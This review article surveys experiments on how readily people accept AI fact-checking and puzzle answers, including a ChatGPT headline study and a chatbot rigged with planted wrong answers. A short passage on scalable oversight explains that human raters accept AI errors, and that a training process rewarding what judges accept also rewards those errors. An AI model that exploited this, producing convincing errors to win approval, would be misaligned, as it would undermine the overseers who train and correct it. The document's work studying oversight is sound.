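# How readily people accept AI verdicts on disputed facts: the experimental and field evidence

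## What deference to an AI verdict is and how it is measured

Deference to an AI verdict means moving one's own judgment toward an AI system's ruling because the system gave it. It usually happens over a disputed claim, such as that a mayor doubled a city's debt or that a common drug prevents COVID-19. A person who already leans one way, firmly or loosely, asks a chatbot about the claim. The chatbot answers that it is true, false or impossible to verify, and that answer is the AI verdict. The person can then keep their view, hold it with more or less conviction, or drop it for the chatbot's. Which of these is wise depends on how often the chatbot is right about such claims and whether it is right about this one, and the person rarely knows either.

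Philosophers disagree about how a person should treat a verdict from a source more reliable than they are. Preemptionists hold that the verdict should replace the person's own reasons, because if the source is reliably more accurate, adding their own evidence back in will tend to make them less accurate. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this view for AI systems because they give no sign of doubt when they are wrong, and many give no reasons that anyone could inspect, so users have little to help them decide when to stop deferring. Lange argues that people should instead treat the verdict as one weighty reason among others. In practice, they would defer by default but reconsider when the claim lies outside the field where the system has proved reliable, when the system has made recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they know something the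 system probably missed. Experiments can seldom distinguish these two attitudes, because someone who surrenders their judgment gives the same final answer as someone who weighs everything and sides with the AI.

### Trust, use and persuasion

Researchers who study how people work with AI mostly use the term "reliance", which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat as a behavior. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, usually toward a system as a whole. The two often occur together, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, someone in a hurry may follow a chatbot they distrust.

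There is decent but imperfect evidence for treating trust in an AI as separate from deference to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow advice when they should. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI system's rulings on claims and found a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and the tendency to follow the system. Trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. However, the same paper reports negative correlations within each of its three experimental groups, which are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

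Using a chatbot to check a claim is also different from deferring to its verdict. A person can ask about a claim, open the documents the chatbot cites, and then reject the chatbot's answer. Counts of how many people ask chatbots such questions show how common the practice is, but not how many people accept the answers.

Deference is hard to separate from persuasion because chatbots usually give reasons with their verdicts. If the same reasons would have convinced the person whoever gave them, the change of mind is not due to the AI's authority. One way to test this is to keep the arguments the same and vary who they are attributed to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with 955 people against their belief in a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim. Some participants were told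 they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar test on COVID-19 conspiracy theories and got a different result. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when participants believed they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they believed their partner was human, even though the human was supposedly only a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed AI as less neutral. The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have biased the comparison, but the difference remained in further checks. They suspect that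 the results of the two experiments differ partly because health is a special case and partly because the public had grown warier of chatbots in between.

The AI label did not add to the effect of the arguments in either experiment, so a large change of belief after a long exchange with a chatbot is weak evidence of deference. A verdict of "false" with no reasons attached would come closest to a pure test. Most real verdicts fall between that and a long exchange.

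### The measures

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of people whose final answer matches the AI verdict. It means little until one counts right and wrong verdicts separately. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the AI's ruling 54.6% of the time overall. Split by correctness, they used 73.4% of the right rulings and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. (Their alternative was to "do more research", which is milder than declaring the AI wrong.)

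Even split this way, the acceptance rate includes people who agreed with the AI all along. Suppose 60 of 100 people already think a claim false, a chatbot rules it false, and afterwards 75 think so. The acceptance rate is 75%. But if none of the original 60 changed their minds, only 15 of the 40 dissenters came over, or 37.5%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, accordingly define reliance only over cases of initial disagreement:

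reliance = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four informative outcomes for a true-or-false question when a person's initial answer differs from the AI's verdict. If the person was wrong, they can switch to the AI's correct answer or keep their own. If they were right, they can keep their answer or switch to the AI's incorrect one.

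All of this requires a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one before showing the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real decisions involve no such guess. Experiments with this design could therefore understate how readily people would accept an AI verdict in ordinary use.

Movement is how much people's agreement with an AI verdict changes after they see it. It can be a change in the share who agree or a distance on a scale. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) that excluded 50, so everyone had to take a side. They counted switches of side separately from shifts in conviction. A person who goes from 80 to 55 on a claim that the AI calls false has moved 25 points without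 switching sides, and a tally of accepted and rejected verdicts would miss that change. Some researchers divide the distance moved by the distance between the first answer and the advice. This ratio, called the weight of advice, is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it fully.

Misinformation research uses another measure, discernment, which is the share of true items a person believes minus the share of false items they believe. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain why measuring only belief in false items is misleading. For example, a person might believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, then use a fact-checking tool that makes them more suspicious of everything, so that the figures drop to 55% and 25%. Belief in false headlines has fallen by 15 points, but so has belief in true ones,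 and discernment is still 30 points. Because true news is much more common than false news, the tool has probably done harm.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke argue that discernment, as a difference between average ratings, also depends on how people use the rating scale, particularly where they draw the line between true and false. Discernment can then appear to improve because that line has moved, even if people are no better at telling true from false. It helps to look at true and false items separately as well, as Guay and colleagues recommend.

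Some experiments also measure how much people's trust in the AI changes, using ratings before and after, typically on a five- or seven-point scale. For the reasons above, this change is evidence about the system's reputation and only indirectly about deference.

Overreliance usually means accepting a wrong AI verdict. Guo and colleagues object to this usage because a person who follows a source that is right nine times in ten will sometimes accept an error, and may have had no better option at the time. They would reserve the word for people who side with the AI more often than an ideal reasoner with the same information would, and they count separately the losses that come from siding with it on the wrong occasions. The objection is fair, but specifying the ideal reasoner takes a good deal of modelling, and most experimenters keep the plainer meaning. In this sense, the term describes only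 what happened and doesn't imply that the person was foolish.

### Who decides what is true

All of these measures except movement and trust ratings require knowing which verdicts were right. For political and general news, researchers usually rely on professional fact-checkers. Warren and colleagues drew their claims from sites such as Snopes and Full Fact. Fresh news has no published fact-checks yet, so *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* used six professionals hired to assess each article within a day, and took their most common rating as the truth. For science, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19 claims that experts had labelled true or false after checking them against journal articles.

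None of these standards is perfect. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that fact-checkers at two American outlets agreed well on whether a statement was false but less well on how false it was. The three professional fact-checkers in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* gave the same category to only about half of the articles they rated. Two-way labels are therefore safer than finer scales, although they force half-truths into one category or the other. Labels based on scientific findings can also go out of date.

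Mistaken labels distort measures of overreliance more as chatbots become more accurate. Suppose a chatbot rules on 100 claims and disagrees with the official label on ten. If three of those ten labels are wrong, three of the chatbot's ten measured errors are not errors, and anyone who accepted those verdicts is counted as overreliant despite being right. If a weaker chatbot disagreed with the labels 40 times, the same three mistakes would have little effect.

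Researchers also need claims with firm answers, so Rahman and colleagues kept only those that reliable sources could settle and whose answers were unlikely to change. Many of the questions people argue about most do not meet that standard. Experiments of this kind mainly test settled questions that part of the public still disputes, and their results may not apply to questions that experts still debate.

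### Acceptance and accuracy

With a yardstick in place, acceptance rates translate directly into accuracy. Let p be the share of AI verdicts that are right, a(right) the acceptance rate for right verdicts and a(wrong) the acceptance rate for wrong ones. On a true-or-false question, a person ends up correct in two ways, by accepting a right verdict or by rejecting a wrong one. So

final accuracy = p × a(right) + (1 − p) × (1 − a(wrong))

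Schoeffer and colleagues give the same relation in a more general form. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let the chatbot be right 90% of the time, and let people accept 90% of its right verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 verdicts:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right verdicts | 81 (ends up correct) | 9 (ends up wrong) |
| 10 wrong verdicts | 8 (ends up wrong) | 2 (ends up correct) |

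Final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, or 83%. That is a large gain for someone who would have managed 60% alone, so accepting most verdicts was sensible. But the same person is nearly useless as a check on the chatbot, having accepted eight of its ten errors.

The person's scrutiny even did some harm here. Accepting everything would have given 90%; the person threw out nine right verdicts in order to catch two wrong ones. With a chatbot this accurate, someone who rejects one right verdict in ten has to catch more than nine wrong ones in ten just to come out ahead of blind acceptance. And for people who cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones at all, Schoeffer and colleagues prove that expected accuracy rises in a straight line with acceptance, provided the AI does better than chance. If both acceptance rates equal a, the formula reduces to

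final accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × a

When p is 0.9, each ten-point increase in acceptance raises accuracy by eight points. Such a person is most accurate when they accept every verdict, but then they catch none of the AI's errors.

Acceptance rates from an experiment may not hold when this formula is used with a different p, because people tend to adjust their acceptance to how reliable a system seems. Experimenters often make half of the verdicts wrong to have enough errors to study, as Warren and colleagues did. Someone who meets an error every other time may stay more alert than a user of a mostly accurate chatbot. The formula also does not account for verdicts of "unverifiable" or for people who decline to answer.

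The gap between being accurate and catching errors matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they can. Developers already train AI systems partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only as far as the raters can spot mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting a reliable training signal from supervisors who are less capable than the system. Some proposals hand part of the judging to other AI systems. Others leave the decision to a person and try to make it easier, for instance by having two AI advisers argue for opposite answers (debate), which researchers often compare with a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer (consultancy). That person is in effect a lay judge, someone without expertise in the matter who decides which answer is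 right. If AI systems outgrow the experts in a field, the experts become lay judges too. The situation is similar outside training, where *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. For a lay judge, a(wrong) is the most important figure, because a training process that rewards whatever the judge accepts will also reward the accepted errors. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become rarer but more convincing as AI systems improve, so better AI will not necessarily lower a(wrong).

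## ChatGPT checks forty political headlines

In an early experiment, ChatGPT's checks did not help people tell true political headlines from false ones, even though ChatGPT identified nearly all the false ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, recruited 2,159 Americans matched to the US population on gender, age, race, education and party. They all saw the same 40 real headlines in random order. Twenty were true and twenty false, and half of each set favoured Democrats and half Republicans.

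The researchers asked 1,049 participants whether they believed each headline and the other 1,110 whether they would consider sharing it online. They kept the questions separate because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share. Each group had four conditions. Participants saw the headlines alone, with a ChatGPT check under each one, with the option to see ChatGPT's check, or with checks written by people.

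Nobody rated a headline before seeing its check, so the study measures changes in belief by comparing groups. If 60% of the control group believe a headline and 50% of those who saw a check do, belief has fallen by 10 points. This design avoids anchoring people on a first guess, but it shows only the net change, because people who moved in opposite directions cancel out.

### How good the checks were

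The researchers produced all the AI checks on one day in January 2023 by asking ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true. The replies were a paragraph long and often had no explicit verdict, so three of the researchers classified each one as true, false or unsure and used the majority classification. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false (90%) and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true (15%) and four false (20%), and was unsure about 13 (65%).

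This was ChatGPT 3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, while the true headlines all dated from August and September 2022. Its data could not have included, for instance, Donald Trump's promise to pardon some of the Capitol rioters. The false headlines came mostly from satirical websites, and many, such as one about Trump threatening to sue the Founding Fathers, were implausible enough for ChatGPT to reject without recent information. Requiring a definite answer would not have solved the problem. When the researchers later required a plain "true" or "false" from a 2024 version, it labeled 12 or 13 of the 20 true headlines false.

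Later systems do far better. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested web-searching chatbots that got 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones right. Finer distinctions were still hard for models from 2024 and early 2025. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, found that these models did badly on the six-point truth scale used by the fact-checking site PolitiFact unless they received summaries of relevant fact-checks. ChatGPT's accuracy in the headline experiment is therefore out of date, but the findings on how people respond to wrong and unsure verdicts may still hold.

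### Why catching falsehoods did not help

Discernment was about 39 points among participants who saw no checks and 4.5 points lower among those who saw ChatGPT's check under every headline. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so the checks may not have reduced discernment, but they almost certainly didn't improve it much. Letting people choose whether to see the checks made almost no difference (−0.3 points). Human-written checks raised discernment by 18 points. Sharing followed the same pattern, with changes of less than one point from the AI checks and a gain of 9 from the human ones.

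Separating the headlines by truth and verdict shows how a checker that flags 90% of false headlines can fail to help. There are five combinations, because ChatGPT never called a false headline true. The changes in belief below compare people who saw every AI check with people who saw none, adjusted for age and education. The last column multiplies each change by that row's share of the 20 true or 20 false headlines, and reverses the sign for false ones because believing them lowers discernment.

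| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) | Contribution to discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| All | | 40 | | −4.5 |

The first row matters most. ChatGPT correctly identified these 18 headlines as false, but this improves discernment only if people who would have believed them stop doing so, and belief in them did not fall. The small rise is statistically significant only in the adjusted analysis, and DeVerna and colleagues leave it out of their main results, so it is safer to read it as no change. Even then, the other four rows add up to a loss of 1.9 points.

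Many participants had probably dismissed these headlines already. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a review of 67 articles on how people judge news, found that people are better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, which leaves less to gain from flagging falsehoods. But some participants did believe the false headlines, and they were hard to persuade. The human checks also called every one of these headlines false, and lowered belief in them by only about 2 points. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled this experiment with nine other datasets and found that people adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgment in only 34% of cases.

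The attention check may also have affected the results. The researchers included a headline about the sky being yellow, told participants to answer yes to it, and dropped everyone who didn't. In the conditions with records, between 50% and 67% of people failed. But anyone who answered yes to everything passed, and would have been counted as believing every false headline regardless of the fact-check beneath it.

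Before adjustment, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, which is overreliance. Surprisingly, calling a headline false did not reduce belief when the headline really was false. The most likely reason is that more people believed the true headlines to begin with, so belief in them had further to fall. ChatGPT's replies were also quite persuasive. When asked about a company that planned to merge with Trump's media business, it wrote that it knew of no such company and called the story highly unlikely.

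ChatGPT gave an unsure reply to 13 of the true headlines, which was most of them, and belief in those headlines barely changed. This was its main missed opportunity, because human checks achieved nearly all their gain on true headlines. Belief in the three true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. These three were already the most widely believed of the true headlines, and ChatGPT's endorsements were lukewarm. One reply, for example, confirmed that Joe Biden has fans but cast doubt on whether "superfan" was a common political term.

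Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9.12 points before adjustment, although earlier research had suggested that people take an uncertain fact-check as a sign of falsehood. One headline was about a Trump voter who wanted Taco Bell shut down for being too Mexican. ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might well want this, which made the invented story sound more plausible. Alternatively, participants may have noticed that ChatGPT flatly rejected most fabrications, and taken its doubt as a sign that a headline was true. That would have been reasonable, because 13 of its 15 unsure replies concerned true headlines. Someone who treated "unsure" as "true" and otherwise followed ChatGPT would have judged 34 of the 40 headlines correctly. However, belief in those 13 true headlines hardly rose, so few people seem to have used this rule.

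DeVerna and colleagues had not planned this breakdown in advance, and some of the rows are based on very few headlines. The finding about unsure verdicts comes from two headlines, both unflattering to Trump supporters. The loss of belief in true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false is better supported, but it still comes from only four headlines.

### When people chose to look

Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, those who opened the check believed the headline 29 points more often than those who left it closed. If opening the check caused this difference, telling people a story is false would make them more likely to believe it.

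The comparison can't support that reading, because the researchers randomly assigned who could ask for checks, but participants chose when to ask. The instructions invited them to ask ChatGPT if they were unsure. Someone certain that a headline is false has no reason to ask, so those who do will tend to half believe it already. Among participants who had to see every check, the same verdicts changed belief by only about 3 points, so most of the 29-point gap must come from who chose to look. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people had already made up their minds and wanted to confirm their view or see whether ChatGPT was wrong.

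Willingness to share a headline was also 29 to 39 points higher when participants opened the check, whatever ChatGPT's verdict. Since the gap was that large under every verdict, the verdicts are unlikely to explain it. A habit of answering yes would produce it, since participants answered yes both to accept ChatGPT's help and to share a story. About half of them opened the checks on nearly all the headlines, while the rest opened only a few.

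The check itself may have caused part of one of the gaps. Participants who opened it believed true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false about 17 points less often, which is close to the 12.75-point drop among those who had to see it. But the fair way to judge the value of offering optional checks is to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and that comparison shows no change in discernment.

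### Party and attitudes to AI

Participants in the control group believed headlines bad for their own party about 7 points less often than headlines good for it. This gap did not alter the effect of ChatGPT's checks on discernment. Pfänder and Altay likewise found that people are more sceptical of politically unwelcome news but no worse at telling true from false.

The one exception was in sharing true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about. People in the control group were about 10 points less willing to share these headlines when they were unwelcome than when they were welcome. Among people who had to see ChatGPT's unsure replies, the gap was only 3 points. This is one significant result among many comparisons, so it may not appear in other studies.

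DeVerna and colleagues also asked participants how far they trusted or feared AI and whether they expected it to benefit or destroy humankind. The effect of the checks on discernment did not depend on these attitudes. Belief in true headlines wrongly called false fell further among people who liked AI, by about 4 more points for each step on a seven-point scale, but that difference did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. In the optional condition, people who liked AI were more willing to share the headlines whose checks they had opened, but because participants chose whether to look, the checks may not have caused this difference.

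### Why the human checks did better

The 18-point gain from human checks is not evidence that people defer to humans more than to AI. The human checks were right about all 40 headlines, whereas ChatGPT gave the correct verdict on 21. Participants who saw the human checks also knew only that they would see fact-checking information, not that people had written it, while those who saw ChatGPT's checks knew the source.

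Accuracy may not fully explain why the human checks were more effective than ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT had been right every time, and each correct verdict had moved belief as much as its actual correct verdicts did, belief in true headlines would have risen by 4.8 points and belief in false ones by 2.9. Discernment would have improved by only 1.9 points. This estimate is rough because the 4.8-point figure comes from three headlines that most people already believed.

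Clarity may explain the difference. Each human check began by saying whether the claim was true or false, then said whether the publisher was trustworthy and gave a few supporting facts. ChatGPT's replies were unfocused, and even the correct ones usually ended by advising the reader to consult credible sources. The survey also included a warning that ChatGPT might be inaccurate, and such warnings can affect how people respond. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed people an automated correction of a false claim about gun control. Prior views had less influence on whether people still believed the claim when they were told the system was 97% accurate than when they were told it was 67% accurate.

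The ChatGPT label could also have lowered acceptance, but the evidence on such labels is mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labeling lowered perceived accuracy among UK adults. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages under an AI label, a human-expert label and no label, and found that the AI label did not make them less persuasive.

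DeVerna and colleagues also collected the human-check data a year after the rest, in spring 2024, because reviewers asked for it. They therefore did not randomly assign people between the human checks and the other conditions, and the two groups may have differed in ways that the demographic matching missed. Such differences alone probably don't explain a gain of 18 points. The gain is good evidence that accurate, clearly written checks help, but it does not show how much it matters who wrote them.

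## A chatbot with planted wrong answers

Most people who ask a chatbot about a logic puzzle accept its answer, even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using a chatbot rigged to give some wrong answers. They chose at random which answers would be wrong, so the puzzles with right and wrong advice were otherwise alike. In the headline experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT made its own mistakes and misjudged only four headlines. Shaw and Nave also preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses.

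### The puzzles

Each participant faced seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check an answer that springs to mind. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but the tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. *Upon Repeated Reflection* warns that people who take part in many online studies can learn such answers, and Shaw and Nave used reworded versions.

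The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, embedded in the survey. Participants could talk to it about anything or ignore it. If they asked about the current puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants then typed whatever answer they liked.

### How often people followed wrong advice

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

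The last two figures include puzzles on which the participant never opened the chat, so they understate the effect on those who did. When the advice was right, people opened the chat 54.4% of the time and, having opened it, followed the advice 92.7% of the time, which accounts for roughly 50 of the 71 percentage points. The other 21 points came from the 45.6% of cases in which people didn't open the chat, so their accuracy in those cases was about 45%, roughly the same as with no chatbot. Because Shaw and Nave assigned people at random, those who opened the chat would probably have solved about 46% on their own. Right advice therefore raised their accuracy from about 46% to 93%, and wrong advice cut it to 20% at most.

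Some of the 80% who followed wrong advice were not deferring to it, because many people would have reached the planted answer alone. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that on 150 puzzles of this type, people chose the tempting answer 55% of the time and the right one 38%. The people who would otherwise have been right are better evidence of deference. By the same rough calculation, wrong advice led more than half of them away from the correct answer.

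Nearly nine in ten participants who would have answered wrongly seem to have followed correct advice. Berger and colleagues found that when correct AI advice contradicted people's own judgment, people adopted it in only 34% of cases. But Shaw and Nave's participants had asked for help and had not committed to an answer first, which probably made them easier to persuade.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. At the end of the first experiment, participants with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without. People who had received wrong advice on more puzzles were not detectably less confident. The third experiment asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle, because a single overall rating cannot show how sure someone was of a particular wrong answer. Average confidence was 82% with the chatbot and 78% without, and whether the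 advice was right made no significant difference to confidence.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on every puzzle but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure reduced accuracy from 47% to 33% on the puzzle without the chatbot and from 52% to 39% on the rest. It did not clearly make people more willing to accept the chatbot's errors. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice 72% of the time under time pressure and 75% of the time otherwise.

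Time pressure made it harder to recover from wrong advice. Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves about 20% of the time. Under time pressure, they did so 6% of the time, and another 14% of the time they rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. But correct advice was especially useful to people in a hurry. Those under time pressure who opened the chat at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles on which its advice was right.

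The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if given a reason to be. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and offered about half of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%). They were more selective, not just more suspicious, but they still accepted 58% of the wrong answers.

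The effect on accuracy is less encouraging:

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Right advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points when people worked alone, but by 15 points when the advice was wrong. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group. People who tried harder solved more puzzles by themselves, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by more. These gaps are approximate because the figures for working alone in this experiment come from one puzzle per person. The same people received both payment and feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped.

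### Trust in AI

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about three and a half times the average participant's odds of following wrong advice after opening the chat. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it. Across the three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking also resisted wrong advice better.

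These are correlations, and Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles. Catching the chatbot's mistakes may have lowered the trust participants reported, which would produce part of the same pattern. The result also differs from the headline experiment, where attitudes to AI did not change the effect of ChatGPT's checks on discernment.

### When the AI is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that measured whether participants would admit they didn't know an answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let participants decline to answer. Little online text mentions such details, and the model they used,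 Step 3.5 Flash, answered nearly all the questions incorrectly.

In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, counting blanks and random typing as well as "I don't know". People who could ask the AI declined 3%. The size of the drop varied between experiments, partly because the rate without AI varied. In the experiment that also asked about confidence, people without AI declined only 17% of the time, perhaps because the confidence question encouraged them to guess. But in every experiment, access to the AI brought the rate close to zero.

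People with AI answered more questions but did not get more right. Without payment, they got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. The AI must therefore have led some people to abandon answers they knew or would have guessed. Yet average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Three of the experiments also tested payment without feedback. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives results for people who had access to AI advice and, for comparison, the paid group that had no AI.

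| Experiment | Declined: AI, unpaid | Declined: AI, paid | Right: AI, unpaid | Right: AI, paid | Right: no AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment explained once | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Advice on request, reminder at every question | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Advice shown automatically, reminder at every question | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 27% |

Payment made people ask the AI less often and raised their accuracy by 5 to 7 points, but they remained far less accurate than people with no AI. Under this payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a participant was more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI reported average confidence of about 74, so by their own estimate answering was usually worthwhile. But the shares in the first row imply that they lost about 6 cents per question, while paid participants without AI lost about 1 cent. Payment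 gave them a reason to be careful but no sign that the AI was unreliable. This may be why it helped less here than payment with feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, although the tasks and the sums also differed.

### Choosing to ask, with nothing at stake

Shaw and Nave's follow rates apply only to people who chose to open the chat, who were presumably more open to its answer than those who didn't. In their first experiment, people left the chat closed in nearly half the cases where wrong advice was available, so they adopted that advice in about 42% of all such cases. We therefore cannot use the 80% figure to predict how many people would accept an unrequested wrong verdict under a headline.

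The film experiments suggest that letting people choose whether to ask for advice does not always matter. When Marcoccia and colleagues showed the advice automatically, unpaid participants declined to answer only 1% of the time, about as often as when they could choose. But those with the choice had asked for advice on about five of the six questions, so the choice had not filtered out many people.

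Both sets of questions covered topics with no political or personal stakes, such as the price of a ball and the color of a film turtle. People had no reason to resist the answers, and few would have held a firm view beforehand. Those who asked the chatbot accepted about 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives a benchmark for acceptance when nothing is contested. Acceptance could be lower on a disputed political or scientific claim, because some people will want the AI to be wrong.

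The benchmark is imperfect in two other ways, with opposite effects. Anyone can check a puzzle answer with a little arithmetic, whereas checking a news story takes outside information, so people might catch fewer errors in news. But the planted errors were chosen to be tempting, and a chatbot's mistakes about news may be less tempting and so easier to catch.

### Surrender or sensible reliance

Shaw and Nave call what they found "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over a specific task, such as a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Their broader theory treats AI as a third system of thought, alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous.

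The experiments recorded people's answers but not how carefully they had thought about them. When people opened the chat and got wrong advice, they followed it 73% of the time across the three experiments, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. Some of these people may have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, in which case they made a reasoning error but didn't give up reasoning. The measure of offloading is even odder, because it includes people who rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle themselves, and so delegated very little.

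The authors regard surrender as sometimes rational. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". But people have to decide before they know whether it is right, so their choice should be judged by whether they had good reason to rely on it. The experiments give some support to the view that they did.

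Even with its planted wrong answers, the chatbot slightly improved accuracy overall. Averaging the first experiment's results for right and wrong advice gives about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. An ordinary chatbot would have done much better. The AI system tested in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* solved 99% of 150 puzzles. If a chatbot were that reliable and the people who opened the chat followed it at the rates in the first experiment, the formula given earlier would put their accuracy at about 92%. Participants had no warning that this chatbot was less reliable than an ordinary one.

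Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI depends on what people have reason to believe about it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results cannot reflect sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants received no feedback that would have exposed its errors. When the researchers tried some leading models on the same film questions, they were often right on all but the hardest. The researchers also acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

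The defense of the participants is weaker when checking is easy. Adding $0.10 and $1.10 takes a few seconds and exposes the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, so even a small chance of error would justify checking for someone who cared about being right. The defense is weaker still for the people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment who had both payment and feedback. They could discover from their own results that the chatbot was often wrong, yet they followed 58% of its wrong answers. That average includes the early puzzles, when they had little feedback, so they may have grown more careful by the end.

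## Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers on X

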